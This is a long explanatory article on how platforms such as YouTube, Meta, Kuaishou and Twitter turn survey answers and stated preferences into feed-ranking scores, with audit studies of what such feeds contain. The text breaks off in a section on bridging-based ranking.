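Even short surveys can get few responses. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, an academic project that sends personalised news by email. POPROX keeps its weekly surveys short by rotating their topics over five weeks and measuring each aspect of the reader's experience with a single question. Very few people took part, and the team is considering rewards. The team can't simply rely on clicks instead, because many subscribers read the headlines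 and never open an article.

Nonresponse also differs between countries. When LinkedIn corrected its app survey results using how active members were and whether they were looking for work, the net promoter score fell by 10.9 points in Germany, 6.5 in the United States and 0.6 in India. Part of the difference between the countries' raw scores therefore came from nonresponse rather than opinion. Language need not be a barrier, at least for some questions. In 2019, Facebook asked people in 20 countries whether comments were of high or low quality, and models based on the answers performed well in languages other than English, according to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

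Random sampling makes surveys harder to game than buttons. If 1,000 people want to bury a video, they can all report it, but if each of them watches it once and the platform surveys 0.5% of views, only about five will be asked to rate it. To defend against coordinated campaigns, platforms have had to cap the effect of reports and blocks or score how trustworthy each user is.

People also try to steer their own feeds. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Some deliberately opened posts to get more like them, or skipped videos they would normally enjoy because they wanted more variety. The study wasn't about surveys, but people who think this way might well answer "dissatisfied" about a good video because they have seen enough of its kind. They would be answering sincerely, but about what they want to see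 next rather than about the video itself.

### Surveys and voluntary feedback

Comments, reviews and dislike buttons also collect opinions, but only from people who feel moved to give them. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) notes that people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to leave reviews than people with moderate ones. Buyers also tend to choose products they expect to like, which pushes ratings up. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) explains that these two effects together produce the familiar pattern of many top ratings, some at the bottom and few in between. Studies reviewed in *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) found that an email request made ratings less extreme and that requests led more customers with moderate experiences to leave reviews.

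People also influence one another when their feedback is public. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, first advertised posts about racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users. People in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas but used one-click reactions less, and their comments were overwhelmingly negative. The researchers then showed the posts to about a million other users, with or without some of those comments. Opposing comments increased further comments, reactions and shares by about 43%. In a separate survey experiment, similar comments reduced donations to the organisation behind the posts by 7.2%. An engagement formula could therefore count a few critics several times, for their own comments and for the reactions they provoke. Survey answers are private, so one respondent can't influence others in this way.

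Missing feedback is also harder to interpret when feedback is voluntary. Someone who doesn't press "not interested" may be content, or may never have noticed the button. On most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used any control other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

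Voluntary feedback can still help a platform predict what other users would say. In 2022 Facebook used signals such as taps on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike. Ranking with those predictions raised its "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3%.

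## Turning survey answers into a ranking score

A feed has to rank posts that nobody has answered a survey question about, for users who have never replied to a survey. Several platforms, including TikTok, predict the missing answers.

### YouTube's satisfaction predictions

YouTube began using surveys after finding clicks and watch time inadequate, according to a history it published in 2021. It first relied on clicks, but someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos of fans talking about it instead. In 2012 it added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also spent time on videos they later regretted watching, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since most views get no rating, YouTube trained a model to predict the rating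 each viewer would give. It checks the predictions against real survey answers kept out of the training data.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) is an insider account of YouTube's ranking system. A single neural network makes several predictions about each candidate video. Some concern engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and others concern satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the satisfaction predictions also include survey answers. The system combines all of these predictions into one score, but the paper doesn't define the exact formula, as Elfrink (2019) pointed out in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much satisfaction counted. The Mozilla Foundation cited the same paper when it argued that YouTube was still putting engagement ahead of people's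 wellbeing.

YouTube has since changed how it combines the predictions. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained function that turns predictions of short-term behaviour into a ranking intended to maximise long-term satisfaction. YouTube also overrides satisfaction for some subjects. A viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company doesn't want to recommend it and relies on human evaluators to identify such videos.

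### From answers to predictions

To train a survey model, a platform first turns the answers into labels, the values that the model learns to predict. It usually uses only two labels, so it has to decide how to label neutral answers. For TikTok's satisfaction survey, Yu and colleagues label "I don't like it" as a yes and every other answer as a no. Their model therefore doesn't learn to distinguish videos people loved from videos they felt indifferent about.

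The model also needs information about the user and the post. TikTok represents users, videos and authors as learned lists of numbers and adds details such as language, region and device. Another approach uses the predictions that the ranking system already makes. Those predictions come from a model trained on a vast number of likes and comments, so the survey model only has to learn how those actions relate to survey answers, and a few thousand answers may be enough.

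The quarrelsome post and the useful guide from the first section can show how this works. Suppose a platform's surveys reveal that people tend to call a post worth their time if they are likely to like it, but not if they are likely to comment on it. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, might then learn this invented formula:

s = −0.35 + 10 × (chance of a like) − 25 × (chance of a comment)

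chance of "worth your time" = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The quarrelsome post has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a comment, so s is −0.85 and the result is 0.3. The guide has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, so s is 1.4 and the result is 0.8. The platform can calculate both results without surveying anyone about either post.

A model with only these two inputs gives the same score to any two posts with the same predicted likes and comments, even if one is full of mistakes. In effect, the surveys only help set better weights for engagement. To score those posts differently, a platform has to add information about the content itself.

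A ranking model must put posts in the right order for each user, which is hard to test. A model can do well on answers pooled from many users just by learning which users are easy to please, and very few people answer enough surveys to check the order directly. Yu and colleagues instead checked whether their satisfaction model could pick out the videos that each user had liked, shared or saved as favourites. The final model scored 0.717 and the original 0.700, where guessing would score 0.5. Because this tests a survey model against engagement, it can't show whether the model is right when survey answers and engagement disagree.

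The predictions should also be calibrated, meaning that their average matches the actual rate of each answer. TikTok's original model predicted about 15% too many complaints about sexual content. Weighting the answers to correct for nonresponse reduced the error to about 2%. Calibration matters when the platform adds these predictions to others. It wouldn't matter if the platform sorted posts by predicted answers alone, because doubling every prediction would leave the order unchanged.

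### Adding the predicted answer to the value model

With one survey question added, the value model becomes:

score = engagement score + (w × predicted chance of a favourable answer)

The quarrelsome post had an engagement score of 0.65 and the guide had 0.35. Adding the predicted "worth your time" answers gives:

| Survey weight w | Quarrelsome post | Useful guide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
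| 0.6 | 0.65 + (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.83 | 0.35 + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.65 + (1 × 0.3) = 0.95 | 0.35 + (1 × 0.8) = 1.15 |

The guide ranks first once the weight exceeds 0.6. If a calibration error made the model assign the quarrelsome post a 0.5 chance of a favourable answer, the weight would have to exceed 1 for the guide to rank first.

Staff have to choose w themselves, because the surveys show which post people are more likely to call worth their time, but not how many comments a favourable answer should count for. A platform can truthfully announce that it ranks by survey answers while giving them too little weight to change the ranking much.

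### Meta's interest survey for Reels

Meta has described a survey model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day it picks a random share of viewing sessions and asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta gets thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse. It then reduces the ratings to two values, using a cutoff it doesn't disclose, and trains its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model on them.

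UTIS is a small layer on top of the main ranking model. Like the invented formula, it takes the main model's predictions as inputs, and it also uses new information about the user's behaviour, the content and the user's interests. It outputs the probability that this user would be satisfied with this video.

In the last stage of ranking, Meta feeds that probability into the value model, where a high prediction gives a video a modest boost and a low one pushes it down. Meta also uses UTIS earlier, when the system is gathering candidates. It combines the predictions into a profile of each user's interests and looks for videos that fit, and it trains some of the models that retrieve candidates to imitate UTIS. This matters because a survey term in the value model can't help a video that the system never retrieved.

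Before launch, Meta compared UTIS with the rule of thumb it had previously used to identify people's interests. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of supposed matches that were real, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Taken together, these figures imply that people gave a favourable answer to about 39% of videos. For every 1,000 videos, the results would look roughly like this:

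| | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Real matches found, out of 393 | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Videos wrongly called matches | 191 | 151 |

The old rule was a very weak baseline, because always answering "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. UTIS is right about 11 percentage points more often than that constant answer, but more than a third of the videos it picks out still don't match the user's interests.

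Meta then ran an A/B test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure, and it doesn't report the length of the test or any margins of error. The engagement gain is surprisingly large for a "modest boost" to some videos, and is hard to judge without knowing which actions Meta counted. The survey gains are easier to believe, although one would expect a model trained on a question to improve the answers to it.

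### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta's researchers have also compared the interest question with two others. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a large, unnamed video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, and reported the results in *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research. The questions appeared at random and, unlike Kuaishou's, could follow videos that people had skipped.

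The researchers' own question, which they call Retentive Relevance, asks how likely people are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Interviews with eight people suggested that most could tell it apart from the other two questions. Its answers were only partly correlated with theirs, at 0.63 for "worth your time" and 0.58 for the interest question, where 1 would mean that the answers rose and fell exactly together.

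The researchers then tested whether each question could help predict who would come back. Their starting model already knew 28 days of each user's history, what she had done that day, some demographic details and how she had responded to the video. They counted her as having returned the next day if she watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos. They then gave the model her answer to one question:

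| Question added | Number of answers | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for similar posts? | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It was also the only question that asked people to predict the behaviour being measured, which may explain the result.

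This result also may not carry over to ranking, because the test compares users with one another, while a feed has to choose between videos for the same user. Someone who is fond of the app may say she is likely to return no matter which video she has just seen. Her answer would then help predict that she will be back tomorrow without showing that the video contributed to her return. The starting model accounts for some of this through her past activity, but probably not all. A question's result in the table may also be a poor guide to its value in ranking. The interest question added almost nothing to the forecast, yet Meta says that ranking with UTIS, which uses the same question, improved retention.

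To use Retentive Relevance in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the survey answers. They treated "likely" and "very likely" as favourable and the two "unlikely" options as unfavourable, and left out neutral answers because these made the model less accurate. The model's inputs include the system's existing predictions of engagement, recent activity, details of the content and signs of negative feedback.

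Instead of multiplying the predicted probability p by a weight, they adjust only the scores of videos for which the model is fairly confident:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it loses β × (0.38 − p), where β is between 0 and 1.
- If p is anywhere in between, its score stays the same.

If the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 in the two-post example were answers to this question, the guide would gain the whole of α, while the quarrelsome post would lose only 0.08β. The guide starts 0.30 behind, so α would need to be at least 0.22 for it to catch up. This design doesn't change a video's score when the model is unsure, but the cutoff is abrupt: a video at 0.77 gets the full bonus and one at 0.75 gets nothing. The researchers set the upper limit so that 80% of the favourable predictions would be right, but aimed for only 60% accuracy at the lower limit.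 Up to four in ten of the videos that the system pushes down may therefore not deserve it.

They tested the change for 14 days. These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% ± 1.3 |

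The paper's text describes these as percentage points, but its table labels them as percentages, which is more plausible for something as rare as a report. The effect on sessions, the researchers' measure of retention, is three extra visits for every 10,000, and the confidence interval comes close to zero. The drop in complaints is much clearer. But the table includes only statistically significant changes, so readers can't tell how many other measures the researchers checked. The paper also doesn't report whether people in the test found the videos more worthwhile or better matched to their interests.

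Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results concern return visits over a short period and do not establish that users benefit in the longer run.

### Training the ranking model on the answers

Kuaishou's method, which Li and colleagues published in January 2026, trains the ranking model itself on survey answers. The researchers worried that a separate survey model, trained offline, would be slow to learn from new answers. But if they simply mixed the answers into the main training data, the answers would have little influence because clicks and views are far more numerous.

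They therefore split the top of the model into two branches. One learns from behaviour as before. The other learns from pairs of videos to give a higher score to the one with the better answer to "Are you satisfied with this video?" A small set of extra parameters, which only the survey answers can change, stores what this second branch learns. The behaviour branch can use those parameters too, and training the satisfaction branch doesn't change the rest of the model.

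A further step transfers people's stated preferences to the behaviour branch. Kuaishou borrowed it from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of answers that people have compared. For each pair of videos, training pushes the behaviour branch to favour the more satisfying one, and pushes hardest when the behaviour branch favours that video by a smaller margin than the satisfaction branch does. Kuaishou then ranks videos using the behaviour branch alone, so its final score has no separate survey term. The company decides how much the survey answers count by setting their weight during training.

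Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of its app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Time spent in the app rose by about 0.4% and 0.3%, and its measure of seven-day retention by about 0.04% in both. Li and colleagues describe the gains in the main measures as statistically significant, but give no margins of error alongside the figures.

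Training the main model on survey answers makes it harder for anyone, including the company, to explain why a particular video moved up. When the survey score is a separate term, engineers can set its weight to zero and see at once what it contributes to a feed. Without that option, the company would have to compare the model with another version trained without the answers.

### How closely predictions match answers

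All these methods depend on predicting survey answers, which is hard. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's answers, though participants said better results were possible in some cases. If half of all videos are worth a user's time and a model labels half of all videos as worth it, a correlation of 0.2 means the model is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Meta's offline figures for UTIS imply a correlation of about 0.4, but the two companies may have measured it differently.

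Weak predictions can still improve a feed because ranking only needs to pick better posts on average. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.2, the tenth of posts with the highest predicted answers would score about 0.35 standard deviations above average in a real survey. With a perfect model, the top tenth would score about 1.75 above average, so the weak model would give the platform a fifth of the possible benefit on every visit. For the author of any one post, though, the prediction is close to a guess.

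The errors also vary by subject and by user. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that a model might perform differently on posts about cats than on posts about politics, so platforms might need to collect extra survey answers where it does badly. Without them, a model that looks adequate overall could be least reliable on the posts where mistakes matter most.

In 2020 Facebook factored predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey question into its ranking of political content. Views of misinformation fell by 12% during a 15-day test, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The question doesn't mention accuracy, so the result suggests that people often recognise misleading posts as a waste of time, or that such posts share other qualities they dislike. But the figure doesn't show whether people thought their feeds had become more worthwhile,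 which is what the question was meant to measure.

### What the choice of question rewards

These results all come from companies testing their own products, and the tests with a stated length lasted between seven and 15 days. Across different methods and companies, they show that adding predicted answers can reduce complaints or improve survey ratings without an obvious short-term loss of engagement. The evidence that users keep coming back as a result is much weaker. Several workshop participants said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but that others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

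A platform that tests several survey questions and keeps the one that best predicts return visits also changes what its survey measures. Suppose the cyclist watches the guide, fixes her brakes and has no further use for videos about them. She might say the guide was completely worth her time but that she is unlikely to return for more like it. After an hour of celebrity gossip, she might honestly say she is very likely to return, while wishing she wouldn't. A model trained on Retentive Relevance would favour the gossip, although the guide did her more good.

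One argument for the question about returning comes from the model that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed, in which people open an app deliberately, even if they then stay too long on impulse. In that model, wanting to come back is better evidence of value than continuing to scroll. Reports and "not interested" feedback also fell in Meta's test, which suggests that the question doesn't just identify videos people can't resist. But a user who has formed a habit may open the app without much thought, and she can correctly predict that she will return without thinking the app is worth her time.

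Cunningham and colleagues explain that a platform can also experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial change. They cite a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a good reason, but it means Facebook had decided what the answers should favour before it asked its users. A fairer comparison of two questions would use each one to rank a different group's feeds, then ask both groups all the questions, including those the platform had no commercial reason to prefer.

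## What feeds look like when ranked by stated preferences

Companies that rank feeds by survey answers have published data on how complaints, ratings and return visits changed, but much less on what the feeds contain. These feeds might be less hostile than ones ranked by engagement. They might also show people fewer posts from their political opponents, since many users would say they don't want to see those posts. Independent researchers have examined both possibilities by collecting people's own feeds, or giving people posts to arrange, and asking what they would like to see.

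### The Twitter audit

The most direct evidence comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, in which Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter before it became X. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they used CloudResearch Connect, a site for paid online tasks, to recruit American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants could take part once in each of four waves, for $10 each time, and 806 people gave 1,730 usable sets of answers.

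Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their algorithmic home page and hid the page so they couldn't read it yet. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. On average, about two tweets appeared in both lists. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two lists mixed in random order.

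Participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, how it made them feel about people on the left and right, and whether it was hostile to the side its author opposed. To give their stated preference, they answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" to whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter.

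The results for political tweets differ from those for tweets in general:

| | Chronological | Algorithmic | Effect on average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All tweets** | | | |
| Author seemed angry | 18% | 26% | +0.47 SD |
| Reader felt angry | 15% | 20% | +0.27 SD |
| Reader wanted tweets like it | 63% | 65% | +0.06 SD |
| Reader did not want them | 13% | 13% | |
| **Political tweets** | | | |
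| Author seemed angry | 52% | 62% | +0.75 SD |
| Reader felt angry | 47% | 51% | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wanted tweets like it | 60% | 56% | −0.18 SD |
| Reader did not want them | 16% | 22% | |

A standard deviation (SD) here reflects how much participants' chronological timelines differed from one another. An effect of 0.47 SD is a clear difference between timelines, even though about three-quarters of the algorithm's tweets expressed no anger. The share of political tweets hostile to the opposing side rose from 37% to 44%, or by 0.24 SD. The algorithm's tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08 SD. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets separately, and its labels showed the same increases in anger and hostility, so the increases are unlikely to come from participants misreading their opponents.

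Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose. They liked its choices less only when the tweets were political, and they still wanted more than half of those.

Milli and colleagues suggest that anger and hostility help explain this dissatisfaction. But the algorithm also changed whose tweets people saw. Among left-leaning participants, who made up 77% of the sample, right-leaning tweets rose from 8% of political tweets to 16%. For right-leaning participants, the share from the left was about 21% in both timelines. Some of the dissatisfaction may therefore come from seeing more tweets from the other side, whatever their tone. The audit doesn't separate the two explanations.

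The timelines compared in the audit also differed in more than their ranking method. The algorithmic timelines included more tweets from accounts that participants didn't follow, and Elon Musk's tweets appeared in them 1,387 times, compared with 151 times in the chronological ones. Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had changed its code to promote him, which he denied.

A newer audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), suggests that some of the pattern persists. X's "For You" feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than its chronological "Following" feed. Left-leaning users saw 80% more toxic content, while right-leaning users saw no significant increase. This comparison can't show whether anyone wanted the posts.

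### Sorting the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each participant from the tweets that person had already rated. They scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and a "no" as −1, then took the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. They had preregistered their main comparisons but not this analysis, and no participant saw the new timeline as a feed.

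Since half of the tweets came from the algorithm and half from the chronological list, even a random selection would have been less angry than the algorithmic timeline. The middle column below gives a rough benchmark for such a selection, halfway between the two original timelines. All the figures are differences from the chronological timeline, in standard deviations:

| | Twitter's algorithm | Random selection (estimate) | Stated preference |
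|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.24 | +0.11 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.09 |

Sorting by stated preference removed most of the anger and hostility that the algorithm had added, and more than a random selection would have. The timeline was still slightly angrier than the chronological one. Sorting had no detectable effect on people's feelings about the other side beyond what a random selection would have produced.

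The fall in hostility was also uneven, because people mostly rejected tweets that attacked their own side. Tweets attacking the other side made up 34% of political tweets in the algorithmic timeline and 33% in the new one. Compared with both original timelines, the new one had a larger share of political tweets from the reader's own side and a smaller share from the other side.

The final paper keeps a variant that addresses this, detailed in its supplement. It takes half a point off any tweet the reader had labelled as hostile. A hostile tweet that she wanted then scores 0.5, still above one that left her indifferent, so the penalty only decides between tweets that got the same answer. Milli and colleagues found that it halved the share of political tweets attacking the other side, to 17%, and brought overall hostility to 0.25 standard deviations below the chronological timeline. People's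 feelings about the other side were slightly better than with the chronological timeline, and the selection satisfied their stated preferences just as well. According to the final paper, it also did not increase their exposure to their own side.

This improvement didn't require showing people fewer tweets they wanted, partly because the question allowed only three answers. Participants said "yes" to almost two-thirds of the tweets, so many of them wanted more tweets than the ten places could hold, and the penalty could be used to choose among those tweets. A live system predicts the chance of a favourable answer for each post, and two posts with scores of 0.81 and 0.79 aren't tied. The platform would have to decide how much predicted satisfaction to give up for less hostility.

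### Whether people see less of the other side

The limited pool of tweets may partly explain why the re-sorted timelines seem to support the fear that ranking by stated preferences will put people in an echo chamber, where they mostly see opinions they already hold. Each person's new timeline could draw on only about 18 different tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked more than half of them. For left-leaning participants, the algorithm doubled the share of right-leaning political tweets, so roughly two-thirds of the right-leaning tweets they rated came from it. It also nearly tripled the share of political tweets they considered far right, from 2% to 6%. Milli and colleagues point out that these participants might have accepted more right-leaning tweets if the pool had included calmer ones.

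The small pool could also have hidden some of the narrowing. There were about 18 tweets for ten places, so the ranking left out fewer than half of them. A platform choosing from thousands of candidates could easily fill a feed with agreeable posts from one side. The audit therefore shows the direction in which ranking by people's answers shifted feeds in this pool, but not how large the effect would be on a real platform.

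A smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, reached a different result. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 through Prolific, another site for paid studies, in October and December 2024. Besides the ten-coin task, the survey gave participants a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them significantly more. The researchers kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news in that feed but then gave the category at most one coin, and twenty remained after interviews.

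In the interviews, participants built a feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They ordered 15 real Facebook posts and could throw out any they didn't want. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had originally received.

They measured the similarity with rank-biased overlap, which compares two lists from the top down. Suppose engagement ranks four posts A, B, C, D and a participant ranks them C, D, A, B. The lists share no posts in the top one or top two, two posts in the top three, and all four in the top four. Rank-biased overlap averages these proportions (0, 0, two-thirds and 1), giving more weight to those near the top. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

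The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than random selections did, by 0.67 standard deviations. Participants tended to rank popular posts lower or leave them out, since ignoring popularity would have produced about the same overlap as random selection. But every comparison used the same engagement ranking of the same 15 posts, so the result depends heavily on which few posts were at the top. The researchers also selected people whose behaviour and answers disagreed, so the study is a poor guide to how common such disagreement is.

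The participants' feeds leaned left and the engagement feed leaned right, but they were similarly mixed. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preferences doesn't have to create echo chambers. Their evidence is weak. They deliberately included posts from both sides, and with only 15 posts to choose from, any feed of more than a few posts was likely to be fairly mixed. Participants were also designing a feed for someone else, and may have felt that a good designer should include both sides.

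Still, participants in the Twitter audit judged one tweet at a time, while the young adults arranged a whole feed, and this difference matters for ranking. Suppose a reader would like one column by a political opponent among every ten posts. If a platform asks her about each post separately, she may rate all her usual favourites above that column, and a ranking based on her answers will then never show it. Item-level surveys can't measure a wish for variety, so a platform that relies on them has to add variety through a separate rule.

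The effect of ranking by stated preference may also depend on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues discuss research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts by people of their own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. People may favor their own political side more deliberately, in which case asking them to reflect wouldn't remove that preference.

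### Personal values and the "For You" feed

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, a team based mainly at Stanford, asked people about their values in general instead of about individual posts. For their 2026 paper, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants described their values using a psychological scale of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A browser extension collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements identified the values each post expressed.

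The researchers then looked only at posts from accounts people followed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. This avoids one problem in the Twitter audit, where the algorithm could also add posts from strangers. X tended to promote posts that expressed obedience to rules, social security and tradition, and to demote those that expressed caring, dependability and concern for others.

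For each participant, Epstein and colleagues compared the order in which the person ranked the 19 values with the order in which the values appeared or gained promotion on X. A negative correlation means that the two orders tended to run in opposite directions:

| Compared with the person's own values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 |
| Values that the algorithm promoted | −0.15 |
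| The same, Democrats only | −0.23 |
| The same, Republicans only | −0.04 |

People had therefore chosen to follow accounts that broadly shared their values, and the algorithm tended to promote posts that fitted those values less well. The mismatch is small. In a second study by the same team, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04, but stayed negative for Democrats, at −0.20.

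This is consistent with the Twitter audit, in which people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. Someone may rank caring far above tradition and still enjoy a post about an old village festival. People's general values are less direct evidence of whether they want to see a post than their answers about that post, so the negative correlation doesn't show that they disliked what they saw.

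To explain the mismatch, the researchers examined what participants did on X in the following 24 hours. The posts they liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to matched much less, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. X gives predicted replies more weight than predicted likes, so Democrats who argue with posts they object to may cause the algorithm to show them more such posts. But the researchers had only 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and they say replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. They acknowledge that only an experiment could confirm the explanation.

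Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the results for likes and reposts suggest the opposite. In the same article, Epstein warns that feeds based on people's stated values could do little more than echo their tastes. His team's audit didn't test such a feed, but in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people who chose how much weight to give different values got feeds that differed substantially from engagement-based ones.

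### What months of use might change

No one in these studies used a feed ranked by post-level stated preferences in daily life. The Twitter audit measured people's reactions to single tweets within a half-hour session, and those reactions may fade or build up over time. In the 2020 election experiment, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between the parties after up to three months on a chronological feed. So small differences in how people feel after each tweet may not lead to a lasting change in their opinions.

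People's answers could also change as their feed does. A reader who says "yes" to ten similar posts on Monday may be tired of them by Friday. And if the ranking stops showing her posts from the other side, the platform gets no new answers about them, so it can't learn that she has become more curious. The accounts she follows would change too, because people tend to follow accounts they discover in their feed. Even a chronological timeline therefore depends partly on the algorithm, since it includes posts from accounts that earlier recommendations led people to follow.

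Creators are even harder to study, because the posts in all three studies came from people writing for feeds that rewarded engagement. If creators had already learned to write angrier posts, some of that anger would be in the chronological timelines too, and the Twitter audit would underestimate the algorithm's total effect. Under a ranking by stated preference, creators might write more useful posts, but they might also flatter their readers' political side, and the re-sorted timelines suggest that attacks on the other side would still do well. If the ranking penalised hostility, some creators would probably look for insults the software didn't recognise.

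An ordinary A/B test would miss these responses. If a platform gives the new ranking to 1% of users, creators still get nearly all of their audience through the old one and have little reason to change. To see how creators adapt, the platform would have to switch a whole country, or a large group of people who mostly follow one another, to the new ranking and keep it in place long enough for creators to notice what it rewards.

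## Quality scores and Facebook's 2020 election measures

When the Twitter audit sorted tweets by what each reader wanted, attacks on the other political side remained because many readers wanted them. A quality score can still push such posts down because it is the same for every viewer. If a platform scores a website as untrustworthy, that website's posts rank lower in everyone's feed, including the feeds of people who love it.

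Most platforms give quality scores substantial weight, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Platforms may do so to satisfy advertisers, regulators or app stores, and for ethical reasons. Workshop participants also generally believed that many kinds of quality score keep users coming back in the long run.

### How platforms make the scores

The simplest method is to pay people to rate content. Google's raters label search content according to written guidelines, and Facebook has used professional raters to judge whether posts inform, connect or entertain. Raters can apply standards that a casual user wouldn't think of, but they may mistake polish for substance. A rater who knows nothing about bicycles might prefer a well-lit video with bad advice about brakes to a blurry one with good advice.

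Paid raters can cover only a tiny share of posts, so platforms train classifiers, programs that predict the label a rater would give. YouTube predicts whether a video is "sensationalistic tabloid content", and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". A classifier reproduces the raters' mistakes and adds its own, because it learns whatever features often accompany a label. If most of the hateful posts in its training data contain slurs, it may also penalise a post in which a woman quotes abuse she has received. Cunningham and colleagues expected generative AI to produce better scores.

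Platforms can also ask the public about publishers. Facebook announced in January 2018 that American publications its users considered trustworthy might reach more people and those with low trust ratings might reach fewer (Facebook, 2018). Such a survey measures reputation, so a careful specialist magazine that few people have heard of could score lower than a famous but careless newspaper. Partisans may also trust whichever outlets agree with them.

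Traffic patterns provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Meta's *Links to Domains and Pages with High “Click-Gap”* describes a demotion for websites that get a disproportionate share of their visits directly from Facebook. Suppose two sites each receive 100,000 visits a month from Facebook, but one gets another 400,000 from elsewhere and the other gets only 2,000. Meta reasons that the second site has succeeded on the feed without earning similar authority on the rest of the internet, usually by promoting low-quality content. But the second site might be a new village newspaper whose readers all belong to the same Facebook group. Facebook has also counted how often people search for a page and how many other websites link to a site, and both measures favour publishers already well known.

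### Approval from people who usually disagree

Several platforms score posts by the variety of people who respond to them, an approach called bridging-based ranking. In this invented example, two posts have the same average approval:

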